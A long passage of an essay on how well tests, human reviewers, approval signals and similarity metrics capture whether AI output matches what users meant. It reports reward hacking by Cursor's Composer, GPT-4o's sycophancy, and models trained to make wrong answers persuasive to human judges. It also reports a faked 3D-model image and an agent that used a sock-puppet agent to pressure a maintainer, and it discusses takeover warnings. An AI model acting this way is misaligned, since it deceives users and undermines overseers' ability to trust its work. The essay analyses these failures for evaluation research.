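SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed as part of their fix, so a patch can break something elsewhere in the project and still pass. Wang and colleagues first ran each project's full set of existing tests on 877 passing patches from three agents, and 7.8% of the patches failed.

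They then built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write tests that pass with one of two patches and fail with the other. It found that 30% of the 877 patches behaved differently from the reference patch. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so they inspected 77 of these differing patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four right, and couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issue didn't specify the behaviour that differed.

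Half of the 22 wrong patches did what the issue asked but broke something else. In SymPy, a mathematics library, creating an ordinary point could fail with an error about imaginary coordinates. One agent fixed this by turning off the check in the mode where the false error occurred, so SymPy then also accepted points that had imaginary coordinates in that mode.

In 27% of the 77 patches, the difference came from a change that only the agent had made, and in 5% it came from a change the agent had left out. Agents went beyond the request more often than they fell short of it, and these extra changes accounted for eight of the 22 wrong patches.

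Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of the passing patches were wrong, counting the undecided patches as right. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the figure would be about 31%.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as UTBoost, is the most aggressive audit. Yu and colleagues first had a language model write tests for untested code near the reference patch. The model then wrote incorrect patches that still passed, and tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of the 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents that had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

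| Check | Passing patches checked | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's added tests | 11,041 | 1% |
| The projects' full tests | 877 | 8% |
| Full tests, PatchDiff and inspection | 877 | 11% (estimate) |
| SWE-ABS's added tests | 11,041 | 20% |

The first and last rows cover the same patches, so the twentyfold difference comes entirely from the tests. An audit may therefore find few errors because its tests missed them.

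Tests can also be too strict. For 53 of the 500 tasks, SWE-ABS at first produced tests so closely modelled on the reference patch that they could reject valid alternatives. The researchers corrected these by hand. Excluding those tasks would lower the share of rejected patches from 20% to 15%.

Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. One issue is a request for Django, a web framework, to pass a database password to another program in a different way. The reference patch converts the password to text first, but 25 of the agents' patches don't, so they work for a password like "secret" and fail if somebody has entered a number. Yu and colleagues count all 25 as wrong. The crash would be real, but their summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, and the person who wrote the issue may never have considered them. Wang and colleagues might have classed such patches as undecided.

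Most rejections look more serious than that. When two of the researchers examined 100 rejected patches, they attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes like the one in seaborn. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports an earlier manual check in which 12.75% of 251 patches from an older agent, based on GPT-4, were wrong but had passed. That figure is between the two groups' estimates.

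### Would a maintainer merge it?

Additional tests can't show whether a project's maintainers would want the code. METR, which ran the developer speed trials described earlier, has twice had people review agents' patches instead.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the projects in the first trial. Its code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its attempts and judged that none was ready to merge.

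Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and one of those four had a fault in its core behaviour. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that fixing each of the four would take 26 minutes, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the original developers took to do the tasks. These estimates are rough guesses by people who don't maintain the projects.

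In the second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each patch. It also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those.

Maintainers rejected about a third of the code that their own projects had already accepted. Standards may have changed since then, and maintainers disagree with one another. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that had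 passed.

Maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal: the patch didn't work, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests much less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional passes had quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Claude models.

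Maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable. Before any adjustment for the human patches, the gap between tests and maintainers was 35 points. It shrinks to 24 if every patch rated above 80% counts as a success. So nearly a third of the unadjusted gap came from patches that the maintainers considered almost finished. The rest includes wrong behaviour as well as more serious quality problems, and the ratings can't separate the two. (The adjusted gap hardly changes, because more of the human patches clear the lower bar too.)

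Whether poor style counts as a failure of intent depends on whose intent it is. Someone who reports a bug would probably accept a clumsy fix that works. A maintainer who has to look after the code for years also wants it to follow the project's conventions, even if nobody wrote that in the issue. I would count a refusal over broken behaviour as good evidence of an error of meaning, and a refusal over formatting as hardly any.

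The study also gave agents a single attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim the agents couldn't write acceptable patches. But these maintainers had no stake in the patches, unlike the many users in live projects who merge their own agent's work.

### Tests that reject good solutions

OpenAI looked for the opposite error, right patches that fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

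| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require one particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the issue never mentions |
| Tests cover behaviour nobody asked for | 18.8% | The original fix resolved three issues, and the agent sees only one of them |
| Other | 5.1% | |

That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, even if all the tasks OpenAI didn't review are sound. An agent that did exactly what each issue asked could fail most of the flawed tasks. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, close to the roughly 84% an agent would score by solving all the other tasks.

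GPT-5.2 solved 31 flawed tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the issue didn't explicitly call for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some tasks or their reference patches from memory. When a model passes from memory, its match with the reference patch doesn't come from understanding the request.

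OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but has since withdrawn that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 tasks are broken too. Human reviewers named weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the most common problem in 9.4% of the tasks, while a review led by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. Weak tests may be more widespread than that. On a sample of 150 Pro tasks, SWE-ABS lowered agents' scores by an average of 16 points, slightly more than on Verified.

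Tests can reject correct patches and accept wrong ones, and these errors can cancel out in the score. Suppose an agent writes correct patches for 400 of 500 tasks and wrong patches for the other 100. If the tests reject 60 of the correct patches and accept 60 of the wrong ones, the agent scores 80%, which matches the share of tasks it got right, but 15% of the patches that passed are wrong.

### Judging the whole deliverable

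Automated tests can't establish whether a logo or an animation is what a client wanted, so Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had people judge finished work in *Remote Labor Index*. The benchmark's 240 freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, game development and video, took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Each comes with a written brief, any files needed and the professional's result.

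Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the brief and with the professional's version, and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well as the professional. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy the items and still fall short of professional standards.

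| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for the same model, probably because early results covered only 218 of the 240 projects. The November figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which also gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

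In 2025, leading models passed 70% to 75% of Verified tasks but completed almost none of these projects. Stricter judging can't explain the whole difference, because the projects are longer and mostly aren't programming. Many of the early failures were also obvious, such as an 8-second video when the brief asked for 8 minutes, and floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches.

As agents improve, their errors should become harder to see. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report on the July results, describes a 3D modelling task for which GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image of its 3D model. Only someone who opened the model could tell that the image was fake. The Center for AI Safety also tried AI judges in place of people. The AI judges ranked the agents roughly correctly, but overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate nearly threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times.

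Human judgement also has limits here. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the work the evaluators saw was unacceptable. Two people who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, so the figure is weak evidence that evaluators would agree about good work. The researchers also expect agreement to fall as the work becomes more complex.

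The evaluators also never met the client. The freelancer who had done each job supplied the brief, which may omit things the client said in conversation or the freelancer took for granted. Judging a whole deliverable can catch failures that nobody thought to test for, but the evaluators still have to rely on the brief to know what the client meant.

### What a recheck can and cannot settle

Few methods can prove a patch wrong as clearly as an added test. Anyone can give the seaborn patch a missing x value and watch it fail, without trusting a reviewer's opinion. Audits can also correct a ranking of agents, or show that the remaining failures on a benchmark are partly due to flaws in the benchmark itself.

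Rechecking can't prove that a patch is right, and the share of errors found applies only to the agents whose patches were rechecked. Most of these patches date from 2025 or earlier, so the 11% and 20% figures may not hold for current agents.

The undecided cases are harder to resolve, because more testing won't help. In one, someone reported that saving a chart from the plotting library Matplotlib causes an error. With the agent's patch, the chart saves properly, but the reloaded copy loses its link to the canvas, the object that draws it. The reference patch keeps the link available, but Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the person who reported the error needed it. A test could enforce either behaviour, but unless that person confirmed it, the test would be based on somebody else's guess. The agent also had to guess, because SWE-bench gives it no way to ask.

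## Training systems on acceptance and approval

Developers train models on tests like those in the benchmarks, and on people's approval. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output gets a score called a reward, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward on people's ratings, usually through a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an output. Some companies now also base rewards on what their customers do, such as pressing Tab to accept a suggestion.

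A flawed measure can do more harm in training than on a dashboard, because training changes the outputs to suit the measure.

### Two ways to raise an acceptance rate

Suppose the developer of tool A from the earlier example trains it on acceptance until the rate rises from 42% to 54%, while users still accept 90% of its right suggestions. That could happen in either of these ways:

| | Suggestions that are right | Share of wrong suggestions that users accept | Acceptance rate | Wrong share of accepted output |
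|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 10% | 42% | 14% |
| More suggestions are right | 55% | 10% | 54% | 8% |
| Wrong suggestions are more convincing | 40% | 30% | 54% | 33% |

The reward is the same in the last two rows, so it doesn't favour the better outcome. Training will tend towards whichever change is easier to make. At first, that may well be improving correctness, because the model still makes simple mistakes that training can fix. But some errors remain because the model lacks information about what the user wants. More training on acceptance can't supply that information, although it can still make the wrong guesses look better.

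### Goodhart's law

The general problem is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people start using them "for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of the problem into four forms. The examples here apply those forms to AI assistance.

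| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure matches the goal imperfectly | The top-rated suggestion is good, but not as good as its rating |
| Extremal | The match breaks down at extreme values | Short suggestions are easy to check, so training shortens them until they are useless |
| Causal | Raising the measure doesn't affect the goal | Informative answers tend to be long, so the model pads its answers |
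| Adversarial | Someone or something games the measure | An agent writes code that recognises the tests and passes only those |

The padding example comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). According to the paper, adversarial effects were not expected in its experiments because the models were too weak to manipulate their reward, and the results might not hold for stronger models.

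How much harm a measure does depends on its errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a simple model:

*M* = *G* + *ξ*

The measure *M* is the true goal *G* plus an error *ξ*. Suppose *G* and *ξ* are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, and the error has a quarter of the goal's variance. An output that scores 5 is then worth 4 on average, so choosing higher scores still gets better outputs, though they are not as good as they look. But if very large errors are much more common than very large true values, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and among the highest-scoring outputs a higher score can mean a worse output.

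*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign case, in which the measure becomes less informative about the goal as optimization pressure increases, but the goal still reaches its maximum. In the strong case, the goal falls to its minimum.

The strength of the optimization also matters. Suppose one output in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward and outscores every output that doesn't. Choosing the best of four outputs would select an exploit about 0.4% of the time, while choosing the best of 5,000 would do so over 99% of the time.

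Acceptance is a fairly safe training target when errors are visible, easy to check and soon corrected. If a phone keyboard offers "house" to someone who wants "home", the user sees the mistake and ignores the suggestion. If users never accept wrong suggestions, training can't raise the acceptance rate by making those suggestions more convincing.

A missing "not" is hard to notice in a fluent sentence, and a long patch takes more work to check than a short one. Some errors are noticeable but take effort to correct. An AAC user who sends a sentence as "good enough" may know that it isn't right, but training a model on that acceptance would count the sentence as a success.

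### Cursor's completion model

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company Cursor trains its completion model, Tab, on users' decisions. Tab handles over 400 million requests per day. Cursor releases a new version, observes which suggestions users accept, and uses the results to train the next one. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The method needs fresh data because it learns properly only from suggestions that the current version made.

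Their simplified example gives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If *q* is the chance that the user accepts, then

expected reward = 0.75*q* − 0.25(1 − *q*) = *q* − 0.25

The model therefore earns more by showing a suggestion whenever the chance of acceptance is above 25%. (The real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.)

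With the invented tools, users accept a right suggestion 90% of the time, so it earns an average reward of 0.65. A wrong suggestion that 10% of users accept loses 0.15 on average, so training would discourage it, but one that 30% accept gains 0.05. Right suggestions earn the most, but when the model can't produce one, showing a convincing wrong one earns slightly more than showing nothing.

The new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss. This is an improvement because unwanted suggestions are distracting. We would expect the same result if training had mainly taught the model when to show nothing, which doesn't mislead users. But the post gives no figures for whether the accepted code was right, so we can't tell whether errors also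 became more convincing.

What counts as a rejection depends partly on how it is defined. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open reimplementation of Cursor's method. In this reimplementation, a suggestion counts as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. If someone spends 12 seconds checking a suggestion and then accepts it, training still treats it as rejected. This favours suggestions that people accept quickly, whether they are obviously right or only look that way.

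### Cursor's coding agent

Cursor later applied the approach to its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release a new version every five hours. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, and runs tests to catch any serious decline before release.

Cursor describes two unwanted behaviours. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Composer normally received a negative reward for failing a task, but Cursor's training system discarded any example with an invalid call, so failures that included one went unpenalised. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

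The other behaviour was asking needless questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and there was no penalty for code it didn't write. Composer began to ask the user for clarification instead of making risky edits, and its editing rate would have fallen steeply if this had been left unchecked. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

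A stable editing rate doesn't show that Composer asks questions at the right times. In the records of developers' complaints described earlier, 44% of agents' misreadings followed a request that left out something important. A question would have helped in many of those cases. If the new reward discourages questions too strongly, the agent will guess more often, sometimes wrongly.

In a live comparison of two versions of Composer, 2.28% more of the newer version's edits stayed in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. A better agent would produce both changes, but as with retention in general, so could errors that users were less likely to notice. Such errors are much harder to count than broken calls or needless questions.

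### Chatbots trained on approval

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

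The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting such behaviour. The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response. It has since added tests for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement, and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics are good.

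OpenAI still calls thumbs-down ratings useful because they usually mean something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former employee whose comments appear in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks including thumbs-up ratings at all is risky. Treating the two differently makes sense for errors of meaning, because a thumbs-up can mean that the answer was right or only that it was pleasant to read.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta used a similar signal in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained versions of a chatbot on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users leave on about 0.1% of messages. They kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and they varied the weight on hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%.

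The introduction says this happened "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the results section reports lower scores on both. Optimising too hard for hearts also produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often leave a heart when a conversation ends well, so farewells and hearts tend to occur together. This looks like the causal form of Goodhart's law, because adding a farewell doesn't improve the answer.

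Approval can rise along with misleading language. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), over 80% of a model's answers received the top rating after RLHF, a 48% increase. On questions about politics, weasel words increased by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. Unverified claims increased by about 4%, as did paltering, which is the use of true statements to mislead.

### Did training make wrong answers more convincing?

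These cases show approval and quality diverging, but not how often people approved wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. In the story task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Its reward came from either a reward model built for the task or one trained on general preferences. The programming model earned its reward when a program passed the two simplest of its tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

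The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, without telling them which outputs came from the trained models. The judges had three minutes per answer and ten per program. Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings.

| Setting | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
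| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last column is *b* from the formula for acceptance rate, measured on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. These results match the bad outcome in the two-tool example. The judges who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes. After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote.

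The story results are much weaker evidence than they first appear. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it had cut the stories to roughly a tenth of their average length. In about 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story, so it couldn't check whether an answer was correct. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and training could mostly improve only how persuasive its arguments sounded.

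When Chandna and colleagues provided the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they argue that the original experiment provides little evidence of how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

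A forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team, who say that cutting long texts is common in practice and that withholding the story from the reward model simulates people who don't have time to check a long document. The second point is partly persuasive, since a busy doctor or programmer may not have time to check either. But a tool that has read the material would also have a chance to become more accurate, and Wen's model mostly lacked that chance.

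The result for programs holds up better. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. Even so, Chandna and colleagues think this probably doesn't explain most of the effect.

A more recent experiment found less harm from a flawed reward. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small code models on 250 short programming tasks. Zhang rewarded one version of each model using the original tests, about three per task, and another using roughly a hundred additional tests. Some wrong programs pass the original tests, and the same ones pass every time, so the mistaken rewards don't average out as random errors would.

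In the main model, the weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points. An audit of the 2,821 suspect programs that had been rewarded found that about 48% were definitely wrong. But the share of such programs didn't grow during training, and the two versions performed almost equally well on new tasks. The untrained models had already made the same kinds of mistakes, so training seems to have rewarded existing errors without teaching new ones.

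The difference may arise partly because Zhang's models could get more reward by solving more of the tasks, and they did improve. The training was also short, and the rewards came from fixed tests. Models may find new ways to mislead users more easily than new ways to exploit such tests. Zhang doesn't claim that the result applies to larger models or longer training.

### The case for live feedback

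Unlike hired judges or people who write tests, users know what they meant. When someone rejects a fluent sentence or rewrites a function that passes every test, the reason may be something no benchmark could have included. Cursor's engineers argue that users are harder to simulate than computers. They also think cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because complaints from real users serve as bug reports. This is a good argument for errors that users notice.

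The usual alternative is to pay people to rate outputs. Han and colleagues argue that such ratings may not reflect what ordinary users care about. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether the ratings reflect stable opinions at all. When the most inconsistent raters were removed, the majority view on whether content was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts.

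Feedback from live use can also become more accurate with time. In the earlier retention example, users kept 42 of tool B's 54 accepted suggestions if they noticed most of the errors, and 51 if they noticed few. They would keep all 54 of tool C's accepted suggestions, which were all correct. A reward based on retention would therefore favour C's behaviour, but only slightly if users miss most errors.

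In its first account of the GPT-4o update, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Cursor expects agents to work on longer tasks, for which users will respond less often but will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. These judgements should be better evidence of whether the agent did what the user wanted.

Cursor wants its training data to come from the current version of the model, but some errors in merged code take weeks to surface. At one version every five hours, a bug found after 30 days would come from a model 144 versions behind the current one. Cursor could still use late bug reports to check whether training on quick signals had rewarded the wrong behavior.

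### How far models might game their grading

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, warned in a November 2026 lecture of a high risk that AI will take over within three years. Part of the concern is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his claim that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for.

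In one of Christiano's examples, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub during a safety evaluation. It then created a second agent that posed as a user and tried to persuade the maintainer that the request was reasonable. This is a much more active way to win approval for code than writing a plausible but wrong suggestion.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward seeking, which such warnings can conflate. Reward hacking means doing something the designers didn't intend that earns a high reward. Reward seeking means reasoning about what will earn a high reward and acting on it. Composer's broken tool calls are reward hacking, but Cursor's description doesn't establish that the model reasoned about its reward. Reward hacking alone can make a tool's errors more convincing. Christiano's prediction of a takeover depends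 on much more, including how fast capabilities grow and whether people can still control the systems.

According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects that better graders and fixing reward hacks will help for the next few generations of models but will not be enough for superintelligence.

If developers penalise every reward hack that an automated monitor detects, training may produce hacks that the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes confining what a model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, which developers remove after training. In the paper's experiments, this could also prevent hacks that the monitors hadn't detected, although the experiments used only small models and simple monitors. The method still needs a monitor that catches some of the bad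 outputs, and a monitor that doesn't know what the user wanted will miss many errors of meaning.

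## Measures of whether output matches what the user meant

Developers can train and test a system only on recorded data, which usually doesn't include what the user meant. Some researchers try to measure directly whether output matches intent, by comparing its meaning or effect with what the user wanted. This is difficult mainly because intent is private. Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can say whether a description of what they want is right.

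The user may not have settled every detail either. In Lahiri's example, a user asks to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one 2 or removing both, and someone typing quickly may not have thought about which. People also leave out whatever they expect any reader to infer. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, compares this to customers who never mention the features they take for granted.

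Intent can also change when the user sees a suggestion. The researcher who trained a model on his own messages once accepted a phrase he hadn't planned because he agreed with it. That phrase would count as an error if compared with his original plan, but as a success if he rated it afterwards. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to record the user's intent before or after the suggestion appears.

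### Similarity of meaning

The cheapest approach keeps the reference text but compares meanings instead of words. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, *a* and *b*, and the usual score is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. BERTScore, a popular variant, pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarity scores.

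Much of the evidence comes from automatic transcripts of people whose speech is hard to understand, for example because of ALS. In *Assessing ASR Model Quality on Disordered Speech using BERTScore* (2022), speech-language pathologists labelled how serious the transcription errors were. BERTScore separated the severity levels better than the share of correct words did.

The improvement can be small, though. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) found that BERTScore ranked transcripts of speech affected by poor muscle control in almost the same order as word error rate did (a correlation of −0.95). One system turned "She wore warm, fleecy, woolen overalls" into "Okay. She wore warm fleece overalls." This transcript keeps most of the meaning but scored only 57.6 out of 100 on BERTScore.

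Dropping a "not" from a transcript barely lowers its BERTScore. *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (Phukon, Zheng and Hasegawa-Johnson, 2025) reports a score of 0.87 out of 1 for "The project deadline is flexible" when the reference transcript says that it is not flexible.

Embeddings of whole sentences have the same weakness. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested nine models on the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Eight scored its negation as more similar to the original than a paraphrase that people considered nearly equivalent, and the ninth scored both the same. The models did better across all the pairs that people had rated as very similar, placing the paraphrase closer than the negation 77% of the time.

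Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a safety check that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The check raised no alarm for any of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. It also passed all 15 faithful rewrites.

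Frias traces the problem to how people write. Reversing a sentence's meaning usually takes one word, while a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly all of them, so a score that penalises changed words favours the reversal. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best models gave the paraphrase the higher score 79% to 90% of the time. Their scores therefore partly reflect meaning, but real messages aren't matched for shared words, and switching the check to one of these models didn't fix the problem. The test sets were small and came from a single project.

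Developers can train embedding models on negated sentences, as in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023), but that wouldn't necessarily help with other small edits. The check that Frias audited did even worse on changed quantities and on "must" weakened to "should" than it did on negation.

Another option is to test whether each text logically follows from the other, a relation called entailment. Phukon and colleagues combined this with BERTScore and a measure of whether the words sound alike:

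combined score = 0.40 × entailment + 0.28 × BERTScore + 0.32 × similarity of sound

The combination correlated at 0.89 with six people's ratings of 100 transcripts, more strongly than any of its parts did. But because the formula adds the parts, a high score on two of them can hide a failure on the third. The sentence about the deadline could get zero for entailment and still score up to 0.56. Entailment models also make mistakes, and one that Frias tried did little better than chance on separately written texts.

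### Language models as judges of meaning

LLM judges have done better than embedding scores. *Assessing ASR performance with meaning preservation* (Tomanek and Martín, 2024) describes work at Google with 4,731 transcripts of disordered speech, which people had labelled as keeping or losing the meaning. The team trained a language model on most of them. On phrases it hadn't seen, the model gave a faithful transcript a higher score than an unfaithful one about 90% of the time. A much smaller model did so 88% of the time, and it did about as well in French and Spanish without further training.

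*Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best models agreed with people on which transcript was better 92% to 94% of the time. That is enough to compare two systems, but an AAC user needs to know whether a particular sentence is safe to speak, which is harder to determine.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMART*, judge each error separately. Their method lines up the output with the reference and gives a language model each stretch that differs, together with the surrounding conversation. The model answers a fixed set of questions about what changed and whether a reader could still recover the meaning, and fixed rules turn the answers into a verdict. The final measure is word error rate restricted to the errors that matter:

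consequential error rate = word edits in stretches that change the meaning / words in the reference

In their example, a speaker says, "There are no new memories added; you have not changed the story." One system drops the "not", for a word error rate of 1/12, or 8%. Another keeps the "not" but adds "Uh, well", for a rate of 2/12, or 17%. Their consequential error rates are 8% and 0%, which correctly rank the second system as more accurate.

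Five people labelled 600 such differences as consequential or not, and Gu and colleagues compared several methods with the majority view.

| Method | Consequential errors caught | Flagged errors that were consequential |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 91% | 21% |
| Language model asked directly | 73% | 76% |
| Language model with fixed questions and context | 83% | 86% |

BERTScore caught the most errors, but about four in five of the errors it flagged were false positives. The fixed questions clearly helped, but the judge still missed about one in six consequential errors.

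Across the four language models that Gu and colleagues compared, the share of consequential errors that the judge missed ranged from 11% to 27%. A researcher counting errors of meaning would therefore get quite different totals depending on the model. Gu and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters little, but they base this on the models' similar overall scores.

All these methods need a reference text, so they suit copying tasks and simulations better than real conversations. Fluent, generic output can also score higher than it should. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), a study of decoding language from brain recordings, found that fixed sentences unrelated to the recordings still got non-trivial BERTScores. LLM judges may be less prone to this problem, but a developer who trains a system against a judge would reward whatever errors that judge fails to detect.

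### Asking the user

If only the user knows what they meant, researchers can ask them. Frisch and colleagues, whose paper on evaluating AAC gave the speeds at the start, suggest two ways to do this. During a study, researchers could record when a user accepts a prediction as "close-enough" and when they feel they have to edit it. Over a longer period, users could review their own logs and rate how accurate the AI-assisted messages were and how much control they had kept. Frisch and colleagues report no trial of either method.

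The two would work best together. For example, a keyboard could have two buttons for accepting a suggestion, one for "exactly what I meant" and one for "close enough", and the user could later review some of the messages.

| When accepting | Later rated right | Later rated wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Exactly what I meant" | success | probably an unnoticed error |
| "Close enough" | harmless compromise | error the user knew about |

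An ordinary log would record all four outcomes as acceptances. Nearly every other usage measure misses the outcome in the top right cell, because identifying it requires the user to look again at something they had already approved.

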